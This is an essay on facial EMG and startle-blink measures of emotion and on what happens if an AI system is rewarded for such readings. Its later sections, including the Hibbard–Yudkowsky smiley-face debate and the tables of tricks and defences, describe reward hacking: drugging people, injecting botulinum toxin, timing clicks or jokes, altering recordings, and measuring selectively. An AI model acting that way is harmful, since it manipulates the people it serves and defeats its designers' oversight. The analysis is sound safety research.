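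It is hard not to blink at a sudden loud noise, but the size of the blink depends on the person's state before the noise, and she may already have spent several seconds thinking about the picture.

### Instructions to suppress or enhance a feeling

Jackson, Malmstadt and colleagues (2000), in *Suppression and enhancement of emotional responses to unpleasant pictures*, tested whether such thinking matters. Forty-eight students looked at 90 unpleasant and 30 neutral pictures for eight seconds each. Four seconds into each unpleasant picture, they heard "suppress," "enhance" or "maintain." For neutral pictures, the instruction was always "maintain," because being told to suppress a neutral reaction had confused people in a pilot study.

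The instructions asked students to change their feelings, not their facial expressions. If a picture of a snake frightened a student, "suppress" meant reducing the fear, and "enhance" meant increasing it. Students could choose their own method, but they were not supposed to think about something unrelated to the picture. To motivate them, the researchers promised $50 to the best 10 percent of suppressors and enhancers, as judged by their "physiological responses."

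On nearly every trial, a startle probe sounded 3, 7, 12 or 15 seconds after the picture appeared. The three-second probes came before the instruction. During that period, blinks were larger for unpleasant pictures, as usual, and corrugator activity was also higher. The table shows the averages after the instruction. Blink sizes are in standard deviations from each person's own mean, and corrugator activity is on a logarithmic scale.

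| Measure | Unpleasant, enhance | Unpleasant, maintain | Unpleasant, suppress | Neutral, maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle blink | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Corrugator | 4.95 | 4.84 | 4.41 | 4.17 |

Both measures rose when students were told to enhance their feelings and fell when they were told to suppress them. During suppression, blinks were about as small as for neutral pictures, and corrugator activity fell nearly two-thirds of the way to its neutral level. Effort alone can't explain these opposite changes, because suppressing and enhancing feelings both take effort.

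Students whose blinks shrank most when they suppressed a feeling tended to show less growth when they enhanced one (r = −0.40). Jackson and colleagues suggest that some people are better at suppressing and others at enhancing. But the two scores share the "maintain" condition:

*suppression score = maintain − suppress*

*enhancement score = enhance − maintain*

If a student's "maintain" average is too high by chance, her suppression score rises and her enhancement score falls. If the three averages were only random error of equal size, the expected correlation between the two scores would be −0.5. The observed correlation is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

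The experiment also suggests that attention can affect the size of the blink. During neutral pictures, students only had to maintain a neutral reaction, but at seven seconds, three seconds after the instruction, their blinks were 0.38 standard deviations smaller than before it. That drop is slightly larger than the original difference between unpleasant and neutral pictures (0.33). Jackson and colleagues suspect that the instruction took up attention. If so, someone might be able to shrink her blinks by concentrating hard at the right moments, without feeling any better.

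### Did the feeling change, or only the reading?

The students may have changed how they felt, in which case the measures worked as they should, or they may have changed only the readings. The study doesn't show which, because it reports no ratings of how the students felt after each instruction.

The students' descriptions of what they did suggest that their feelings changed. To suppress a feeling, 27 students mostly rationalized the picture or distanced themselves from it, for example by imagining that it was fake. Another 19 mostly looked for something positive, such as a wounded soldier returning to his family. To enhance a feeling, some imagined themselves or a loved one in the scene, which enlarged the blink more than dwelling on the worst details did (p = 0.05).

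However, the $50 prize rewarded students for their physiological responses, not for how they felt. With electrodes above their eyebrows, some may have guessed that relaxing the forehead would help them win. This would do little to shrink the blink, but it could explain some of the change in corrugator activity.

A better experiment would give the same people both kinds of instruction. On some trials, they would try to change the feeling and leave their faces alone. On others, they would let the feeling take its course and try to change only the reading. They would rate their feelings every time, and their pay wouldn't depend on either the readings or the ratings. The results could then distinguish three possibilities:

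| What the person changes | Reading | Rating of the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling | Changes | Changes |
| Only the face or reflex | Changes | Stays the same |
| Only what she reports | Stays the same | Changes |

The ratings would also need checking, because someone trying to feel less upset may report success out of politeness. The researcher could let participants give up a little of their pay to avoid seeing a picture again. If suppression has really made a picture less upsetting, they should be willing to give up less to avoid it.

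*Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* (Trentini and Dan-Glauser, 2024) came close to this design. Its 102 students viewed 72 positive and 72 negative pictures while continuously rating their feelings with a dial. In some blocks they practiced reappraisal (changing how one interprets a situation) and had to look at the pictures with detachment, as a scientist would. In others they had to report what they felt but "not let the emotion affect your face and physiological reactions." In the rest they reacted naturally.

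In one study, when students tried to keep the emotion off their faces and bodies, their corrugator activity during negative pictures fell but their negative feelings stayed about the same. Reappraisal reduced both. A lower corrugator reading can therefore mean that someone feels better or is hiding her feelings. The study didn't measure the startle blink, so it doesn't show whether people can change the blink without changing the feeling.

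### How far people can control their faces

People may be unable to hide a reaction completely. Ulf Dimberg, Monika Thunberg and Sara Grunedal tested this in three experiments published in 2002. They showed people positive and negative pictures and asked them to frown or smile as quickly as possible, or not to move their facial muscles at all. People found it easier to frown at negative pictures and to smile at positive ones. Even when they tried not to react, their muscles responded slightly, toward a frown for negative pictures and a smile for positive ones.

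This is consistent with Trentini and Dan-Glauser's result, because people can reduce a reaction without eliminating it. Trentini and Dan-Glauser averaged muscle activity over eight seconds, so even if students couldn't control a brief first reaction, they could have lowered the average by relaxing their faces afterward. The first moments after an unexpected event may therefore be more revealing than later ones, but this advantage probably shrinks if people know what is coming and can prepare.

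Faking a reaction is much easier. A deliberate smile or frown usually produces a far larger signal than a reaction to a picture, so researchers could discard suspiciously large signals. But this wouldn't catch someone who tensed her cheek only slightly.

Recording a second measure, such as skin conductance, might help reveal suppression. In *Anxiety, not regulation tendency, predicts how individuals regulate in the laboratory*, participants were more likely to be suppressing a reaction, rather than reappraising the picture, when their skin conductance was higher. But the relationship was weak. In the statistical model, a one-unit rise in skin conductance would lower the probability of reappraisal from 50 percent to 47 percent.

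Walla suggests a similar check for smiles. He argues that if someone smiles while her heart rate or skin conductance is low, an AI system could infer that the smile is a social performance. This inference is risky because skin conductance mainly reflects arousal, so a contented person smiling at an old photograph might show the same combination.

### From pictures to electric shocks

An unpleasant picture can't hurt anyone, so people may find it easier to calm themselves about a picture than about a real threat. Lissek, Orme and colleagues (2007), in *Emotion regulation and potentiated startle across affective picture and threat-of-shock paradigms*, compared pictures with a threat of shock in 47 healthy adults. In one part, participants saw unpleasant and neutral pictures. In the other, they saw the word "SAFE" or "SHOCK?", which meant they might receive a shock to the wrist. They received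 three shocks during the task. The spoken instructions were the same as in Jackson's experiment.

In both tasks, blinks were smallest when people suppressed their feelings and largest when they enhanced them. Suppression reduced the blink by a similar amount in each, about a third of a standard deviation for pictures and 0.40 standard deviations for threat of shock. With pictures, this made blinks about as small as during neutral pictures. Under threat of shock, blinks remained well above the safe level because the threat had enlarged them much more than the pictures had. Participants also rated suppression as harder under threat (5.7 out of 10) than with pictures (4.9).

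Someone who is badly frightened may therefore be unable to reduce her blinks to a calm level, even if she can make them somewhat smaller. This partly supports Walla's claim that the blink is hard to suppress. But a researcher who doesn't know how large her blinks would have been without suppression could still mistake strong fear for mild fear.

People who could reduce their blinks during pictures were no better than others at reducing them under threat of shock (r = 0.05). Lissek and colleagues conclude that the two tasks require different methods. Nearly half of the participants told themselves that a shock was unlikely, but few used that approach for pictures. About 30 percent distanced themselves from the pictures, for example by reminding themselves that the events weren't real, and nobody did this with shocks.

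Poor reliability could also explain the missing correlation, because each person's suppression score compared only six blinks with six others.

The experiment has the same ambiguity as Jackson's. After each part, participants rated their anxiety for the part as a whole, not for each instruction, so the ratings can't show whether suppression made them less afraid. They also expected a $50 bonus for raising and lowering their physiological arousal by 10 percent. About half said they slowed their breathing to suppress their reactions, and a few relaxed their muscles. These methods might calm a person, change the reading directly, or both. None of the methods participants described was reliably linked to how much their blinks changed.

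### Weaker effects and null results

Later studies generally find that people can change these measures, but the effects are often smaller than Jackson's. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) covers 78 studies in which healthy adults tried to reduce negative feelings. These attempts had consistent, medium-sized effects on the startle blink and the corrugator, but the effects on heart rate, skin conductance and similar measures were small on average and very inconsistent.

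The size of the blink reduction varied widely between samples. Jackson's students reduced their blinks by about one standard deviation, and a later group of 61 people by about half a standard deviation. Another study had two samples of 12 people, with reductions of 0.75 and 0.09 standard deviations. With so few people, much of that difference could be due to chance.

People can also reduce signs of pleasure. In *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation*, 156 people looked at pleasant pictures for eight seconds, then either kept looking or reinterpreted them in a neutral or negative way. Zygomaticus activity began to fall within about a second and a half of the instruction to reinterpret, and it fell about equally for both kinds of reinterpretation. But corrugator activity rose more when people looked for a negative meaning, by up to 24 percentage points, compared with a brief rise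 of about 7 points when they looked for a neutral one.

Some evidence links deliberate changes in these readings to changes in feeling. In *Emotion regulation in heavy smokers*, reappraising unpleasant pictures lowered both corrugator activity and participants' ratings of their arousal. When participants tried to reduce their reactions to pleasant pictures, both measures increased. But arousal can change without valence changing, so this is only indirect evidence that people felt better or worse.

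Instructions can also fail to change the readings. In *How do emotionally intelligent individuals react to other people's emotions?*, Gillioz, Nicolet-dit-Félix and colleagues (2025) recorded 144 women as they watched videos of other women describing good or bad experiences. Participants first watched naturally, then imagined themselves in the speaker's place, and finally tried to distance themselves from her.

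Distancing did not significantly change activity in the corrugator or the zygomaticus compared with natural viewing. Taking the speaker's perspective increased the difference in zygomaticus activity between positive and negative videos but didn't reliably affect the corrugator.

Distancing didn't significantly lower reported arousal either, so the recordings may have stayed flat because the instruction didn't work. Participants found it harder to follow than the other instructions. It also always came last within each set of videos, when reactions might have changed for other reasons, and each person watched only one positive and one negative video under each instruction. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can't control these muscles when someone is telling them a story. But it shows that asking people to distance themselves doesn't guarantee a change in feeling or the readings.

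### Botulinum toxin in the frown muscle

A drug can change a reading by acting on the muscle, the reflex or the feeling. Botulinum toxin (Botox) acts on the muscle by stopping nerve endings from releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that makes muscles contract. Doctors inject it between the eyebrows to smooth frown lines, and the effect usually lasts three or four months.

During that time, the corrugator can barely contract, so her recordings would show little response to a picture of a mutilated body even if it upset her. An experimenter could detect this by asking her to frown on purpose, since a weakened muscle would produce an unusually small signal. An injection into the muscle around the eye could reduce the startle blink in the same way.

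Some psychiatrists argue that botulinum toxin also improves mood. They think the brain uses signals from the frowning face as evidence that something is wrong, so a person who frowns less will feel less depressed. In a 2012 trial by Axel Wollmer and colleagues, 30 patients whose depression had not responded well to medication received either the toxin or a placebo. After six weeks, depression scores had fallen by 47 percent with the toxin and 9 percent with the placebo.

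A larger trial, reported by Mitchell Brin and colleagues in 2020, was less encouraging. In it, 255 women with depression received one of two doses or a placebo. After six weeks, the benefit of the lower dose narrowly missed statistical significance, and the higher dose did no better than the placebo. Patients in such trials can often tell which treatment they received by trying to frown in a mirror, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

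Even if the treatment relieves depression, corrugator activity can't show how well it has worked, because the injection would lower the reading whether or not the patient felt better. A doctor would need to ask patients how they feel or use a measure that doesn't depend on the treated muscle.

### Anti-anxiety drugs and alcohol

Sedatives pose a different problem because they can weaken the startle reflex itself. Suppose someone's blink averages 80 µV when she is safe and 116 µV under threat of shock. If a sedative halves every blink, the averages become 40 and 58 µV. Her modulation score, the difference between the two averages, falls from 36 to 18 µV, as if she were half as afraid. But the threat still enlarges her blink by 45 percent, so these figures are no evidence that she is less afraid. A researcher testing a drug should report the average blink size in the safe condition as well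 as the difference.

Benzodiazepines, a common class of anti-anxiety drugs, have produced conflicting results. Lissek and colleagues cite two studies in which these drugs did little to reduce the larger blinks people show when they expect a shock, and three that suggest the drugs do reduce them. In one of the first two, diazepam (Valium) interfered with learning to fear a signal but did not reduce the larger blinks once people had learned the fear.

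The type of threat may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2006 study by Christian Grillon and colleagues, the benzodiazepine alprazolam reduced the increase in startle in situations where shocks were unpredictable, but not the additional increase when a signal warned of a shock. The drug may therefore relieve general unease more than fear of an immediate danger. If so, a researcher who measured only the response to the warning signal could wrongly conclude that the drug does not reduce anxiety.

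Alcohol also seems to affect both the reflex and the reaction to a threat. In 1995, Werner Stritzke, Christopher Patrick and Peter Lang found that a moderate dose made blinks smaller overall, but that they were still larger during unpleasant pictures than during pleasant ones.

In a 2009 experiment, Christine Moberg and John Curtin gave some participants enough alcohol to reach roughly the legal driving limit in most American states. The alcohol reduced the effect of threat on the blink more when shocks were unpredictable than when they were predictable. A general weakening of the reflex would not easily explain this difference, so the drinkers may have been less anxious about the unpredictable shocks. But alcohol also narrows attention, and people who think less about a possible shock may blink less strongly for that reason.

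Drugs that act on the brain can also cause readings to no longer match what people report. In Korb's experiment, naltrexone changed people's smiles but not their ratings of liking.

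## What would happen if an AI system were rewarded for better readings?

Suppose an AI system chooses a woman's music, news or medicine, and its designers reward it when she shows low corrugator activity, high zygomaticus activity and small startle blinks. These readings are a proxy for how she feels, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. The system is an optimizer, which is any person, organization or AI system that chooses actions to raise a given score. It could choose actions that raise the score without making her feel any better.

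### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He didn't think rules could keep very intelligent machines safe, because rules are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building this recognition into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Those machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and work toward it. Hibbard warned against reducing the goal to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

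Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that a drug he called "euphoride" or vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy such a machine's goal. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003), in an email titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would think about the long term and learn that happiness goes with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This example may work against him, because he presumably rejects the recording out of care for his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine rewarded only for the sound would have no reason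 to reject it.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email titled *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as the designers intended. He gave the example of a story, which may be untrue, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize cloudy weather, a rule that fitted the photographs just as well. Similarly, if a machine learns from photographs of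 smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" may both fit. A more intelligent machine could easily tell a person from a drawing, but that ability wouldn't make it use the rule its designers intended.

Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004. Hibbard (2006) described the new version in the earlier of two emails with the same title. The machine would keep learning to recognize happiness and get a reward when people agreed with its judgments. A separate process would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. In the later email, Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, so a machine rewarded for matching their judgments would learn not to count a smiley face as one.

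### Recognizing happiness and getting a reward for it

The dispute combines the question of whether a machine can recognize happiness with the question of what earns it a reward. If a hospital pays a nurse a bonus for every patient who stops frowning, she earns it when a sedated patient stops frowning, even if she knows the patient is no happier than before.

In Hibbard's design the two questions are closely connected, because the reward comes from the machine's own recognition of happiness. If that recognition were as good as a person's, the machine would get no reward for drawings, so his reply is reasonable as far as drawings go. It is weaker if designers fix the recognition early, while the machine is still simple, because the machine may later be able to create things that never appeared in its training.

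Yudkowsky adds in *Magical Categories* that even a machine that knew exactly which expressions count as human smiles could still force people's faces into permanent smiles. He makes a similar objection to the 2004 version, which he thinks would lead the machine to produce endless copies of something like a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

This objection applies more strongly to a reward based on facial EMG than to Hibbard's design, because the EMG reward doesn't involve recognizing happiness. If botulinum toxin has weakened someone's corrugator, the electrodes correctly record low activity. Since the measurement is already accurate, better recognition can't help unless the designers also change the reward.

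People later disagreed about what Yudkowsky's objection had shown. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and also hard to get an AI system to pursue what that function favors. Barnett thinks the first problem now looks easier than they had expected, because GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 solved the second problem.

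Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the argument was always about what an AI system would pursue, not what it would understand. *Magical Categories* supports both readings. It describes the real problem as "one of communication," which suggests that the concept is hard to teach, but in its example of the forced smiles, the machine has learned the concept perfectly.

Barnett's point suggests an improvement on electrodes alone. Designers could describe a situation to a language model, ask whether the person in it was happy or merely sedated, and base the reward on the answer. This would probably rule out smiley faces and botulinum toxin. But the model's answer would then be the proxy, and a model that answers ordinary questions well might still misjudge situations that another system had designed to get a favorable answer.

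### What happened when systems learned from faces

The discussion so far has relied on argument, but several experiments have trained real systems using facial expressions, although some of the best-known ones did not use the expressions as the reward.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) trained a simulated gripper to choose the right grip for each object. A webcam followed 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. The reward came from a button the user pressed when the gripper did something wrong. The system learned which expressions tended to come before a button press, so it could correct itself first. In the hardest task, with a new object every time, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times, compared with 624 for a system that couldn't see the face.

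The gripper learned to keep changing its grip until the user gave a "go ahead" expression. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the gripper pleased anyone. The researchers had trained the only user and asked them to make clear, repeatable expressions, so the expressions were in effect deliberate commands.

For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario. They used TAMER, a framework in which a system learns from a person's approval and disapproval. Visitors gave this feedback by pressing keys while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would count too, but the live system learned only from the key presses.

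Afterward, the researchers trained a program to guess from two seconds of video whether each key press was positive or negative. It was right 66 percent of the time for visitors with no special instructions, and 78 percent of the time for those who thought their expressions counted and could also see how their friends or family were doing. In a simulation based on the second group's faces, the character scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the key presses themselves. With the other groups' faces, it did only slightly better than with random feedback.

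Visitors exaggerated their expressions if they thought those expressions counted. This made their faces easier to read, but also more like deliberate messages. If people know that an AI system learns from their faces, they may smile to encourage it rather than because they feel good.

Researchers have also used facial expressions as the reward itself. Li and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Goren Gordon and colleagues, in which a robot tutor worked with 34 preschool children over two months. Software estimated from each child's face how pleasant the child's feelings were and how engaged the child was, and the robot's reward combined the two estimates. The robot learned to motivate different children in different ways.

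Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. They recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches, then trained the program to draw sketches predicted to make people look more amused and contented, and less sad or intent. New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the results. The training improved more than the facial readings, since people in a separate test preferred the new program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

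The program also came to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. Viewers may have liked these cats more, but people tend to copy smiles they see, so a smiling cat could improve the reading without being a better drawing. Jaques and colleagues noticed other misleading smiles. People smiled at the idea of an AI system drawing, at their own faces on the webcam and, in one case, at a scribble.

In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) filmed 33 people looking at AI-generated images they had requested, aiming to score images automatically from people's faces. Lowered brows correlated with lower ratings (−0.18), and smiles correlated only slightly with higher ones (0.08). Smiles were more closely related to how extreme a rating was, whether high or low (0.14). A system rewarded for smiles might therefore learn to make some images so bad that people laugh at them.

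### Newer signals

Researchers have recently trained systems on other signals that people give without meaning to. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while people read answers from language models. With these signals added, predictions of which answer a person preferred were correct 64 percent of the time, up from 55 percent. They then trained eight language models on the predicted preferences, and the answers improved nearly three times as much as with predictions from text alone. The researchers expect future assistants to use facial expressions as well.

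In the study, people looked at different parts of the left and right answers when the two appeared side by side, so the layout affected gaze. Their mouse movements also matched their gaze more closely when an answer was long, because they had to scroll. A model trained on gaze and mouse signals might learn to change the layout or length of its answers instead of improving their quality.

Something like this has already happened with ratings that people give on purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

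Other researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Part of its reward came from a brain response that people show when they see a mistake:

*reward from EEG = 1 − estimated probability that the person saw a mistake*

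Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 percent of the time with this reward. It never succeeded with a simple reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and it succeeded 54 percent of the time when the researchers also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path. But the EEG came from old recordings of 12 people watching a robot in a different experiment. Nobody was reacting to the arm as it learned, so it could not learn how to change a person's reading.

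*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that EEG sped up learning in a similar task. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes training a model to predict people's EEG responses from pictures of a driving scene, then using its predictions as part of the reward for a self-driving system. This avoids having to record a person continuously, but the system could then exploit errors in the predictions as well as weaknesses in the signal.

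Designers can also use expressions without making them a reward. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) included information about a simulated student's face in a language model's instructions. The model could respond to a look of confusion, but it didn't learn to make the student look happier.

None of these systems learned from facial EMG or the startle blink, and no well-known system has. Predictions about a system that did therefore depend on what is known about the measures and on experience with other rewards.

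### Five ways to improve a reading

The table sorts the ways of improving a reading into five kinds, with an example for each measure.

| What the system does | Facial muscles | Startle blink |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the person's life | Helps her leave a job she hates, so she frowns less | Helps her move away from a violent neighbor, so she is less often afraid |
| Causes a brief pleasant state | Plays a funny clip before each recording | Shows an erotic picture a few seconds before each noise |
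| Acts on the muscle or reflex | Persuades her to have botulinum toxin injections between her eyebrows | Plays a soft click a tenth of a second before each noise |
| Acts on the sensor | Reduces the recorded signal from the brow | Reduces the recorded signal from below the eye |
| Chooses when and whom to measure | Records her after jokes but never while she does her taxes | Tests her late in a session, when her blinks have weakened |

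Only the first row is clearly what the designers wanted. In the second row, the person feels better, but perhaps only for the few seconds being measured. In the last three, she may feel no better. The soft click, for example, can shrink the blink through prepulse inhibition regardless of how she feels.

An AI system could discover the effect of soft clicks by trial and error, without knowing anything about reflexes, if it tried different background sounds and repeated those that came before smaller blinks. Experiments on people have shown that clicks, drugs and botulinum toxin can change the readings, but it is a prediction that an AI system would discover and use them.

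Designers could reward the modulation score, the difference from a neutral condition, instead of the raw reading. The system would then gain less by shrinking the whole signal, particularly if the designers expressed the difference as a percentage. But it could improve the score by making the neutral condition worse. Suppose a person's corrugator activity averages 3.1 µV during neutral pictures and 2.7 µV during pleasant ones, a modulation score of −0.4 µV. If the system plays an irritating sound during the neutral pictures and raises their average to 4.0 µV, the score becomes −1.3 µV. The person would appear to have enjoyed the pleasant pictures about three times as much, even though the only change was that the sound made the session more irritating.

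### Why a wider search can give a worse result

An imperfect reading can still be useful for choosing among ordinary options. Suppose a system compares several ways for someone to spend an evening. Valence and the reading both follow a bell curve across these options and have a correlation of 0.5. (Statisticians call this relationship jointly normal.) Higher readings are better, and both quantities are in standard deviations from the average evening. If the system picks the evening with the best reading, the average gain is:

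*gain in valence = correlation × average reading of the best option*

The highest reading among 100 possible evenings averages about 2.5, and the gain in valence is about 1.25. Among 10,000, the highest reading averages about 3.85, and the gain is about 1.9. A wider search therefore still finds better evenings, but only about half of the improvement in the readings reflects a gain in valence.

Suppose there is one more option, such as an evening of soft clicks, that raises the reading by 6 and leaves valence at its average. The chance that any of 10,000 ordinary evenings would have a higher reading is about one in 100,000, so the system will almost certainly choose the clicks, with no gain in valence. It would choose them even if they made her miserable, because valence affects the choice only through the reading.

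The next table shows what happens if one option in every 1,000, on average, is a trick of this kind.

| Options compared | Average reading of the best ordinary option | Gain in valence without tricks | Chance of at least one trick | Average gain in valence with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 63% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

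When tricks are available, a system that compares 100 evenings does better than one that compares ten, but a system that compares 10,000 achieves nothing. A researcher who tested the reward on a small scale would see only the improvement. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes one contributor's example of the same concern, in which an AI system makes people smile in early tests, so the method seems to work, but later fills the universe with smiley faces.

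The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how common such tricks are, and a real system would learn from experience instead of picking from a random list. The correlation of 0.5 is also high for one person. In the virtual reality headset, corrugator activity had a correlation of only −0.20 with valence, and using that strength would reduce every gain in the table by 60 percent.

### Defences

**Combining channels.** It might be harder for a system to improve several measures at once. Suppose two channels each correlate at 0.5 with valence, with unrelated errors. Their average correlates at about 0.63 with valence, so the best of 100 ordinary options gives a gain of about 1.6 instead of 1.25.

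Averaging doesn't stop the tricks, though. An option that raises one channel by 6 and leaves the other unchanged still has a combined score 3.8 standard deviations above average, which usually beats the best of 100 ordinary options. Judging each option by its worse channel is safer, because this trick would then score zero and the system would need a trick that improved both channels.

An AI system rewarded for better readings could cheat by giving a person a strong sedative, which would probably reduce frowning, the startle blink and skin conductance together. Designers could also require more zygomaticus activity, since a very drowsy person rarely smiles. But a drug that made the person euphoric might satisfy that requirement.

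If a separate device plays the startling noise at random times, the system can't time a joke or a soft click to come just before it. This only works if the system can't predict the noise or act continuously. For example, it could play four soft clicks every second, so that one nearly always came shortly before the noise. Random timing also doesn't protect against a sedative that lasts all day.

Asking someone how she feels can reveal that she is unhappy even though her brow is smooth. This works best if her answers don't affect the system's reward. Otherwise the system could learn to ask just after a joke, or to make her feel guilty about complaining. Hibbard's 2004 proposal has this weakness, because people's agreement helps determine what the machine counts as happiness.

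The next table shows how these defences would probably work against different tricks. It is based on how the measures work, not on tests with trained AI systems.

| Trick | Judging by the worse channel | Random probes | Asking the person separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes just before each recording | Little help, since several channels may improve | Helps | Helps if the question covers the whole day |
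| Botulinum toxin in the brow | Helps, since the blink may not change | No help | Helps |
| A soft click before each noise | Helps, since her frown may not change | Helps unless the clicks are constant | Helps |
| A sedative | Little help unless one channel requires smiling | No help | May fail if she feels calm or confused |
| Altering the recordings | Helps unless the system alters every channel | No help | Helps |
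| Measuring only cheerful people | No help | No help | No help unless others are asked too |

A euphoric drug is harder to classify than a sedative. Someone who takes it may smile, relax her brow, blink weakly and honestly say that she feels wonderful. If the designers wanted only pleasant feelings, the readings are right. If, like Hibbard, they wanted her to have friends, freedom and good health, they can't learn from any measure of valence whether they succeeded.

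Designers could reward the system for something else and use facial EMG or startle only to check on it occasionally. The system would then have no direct incentive to change the readings. An independent team should choose whom to test and keep the equipment out of the system's control. The team should also test many people, because one person's scores are unreliable.

An audit can still become a reward by accident. If developers test ten versions of a system and release the one with the best readings, the selection is fairly weak, and in the example above it almost never picks a trick. But if they automatically test thousands of versions and keep whichever scores highest, they are optimizing the readings even though no version was trained on them.
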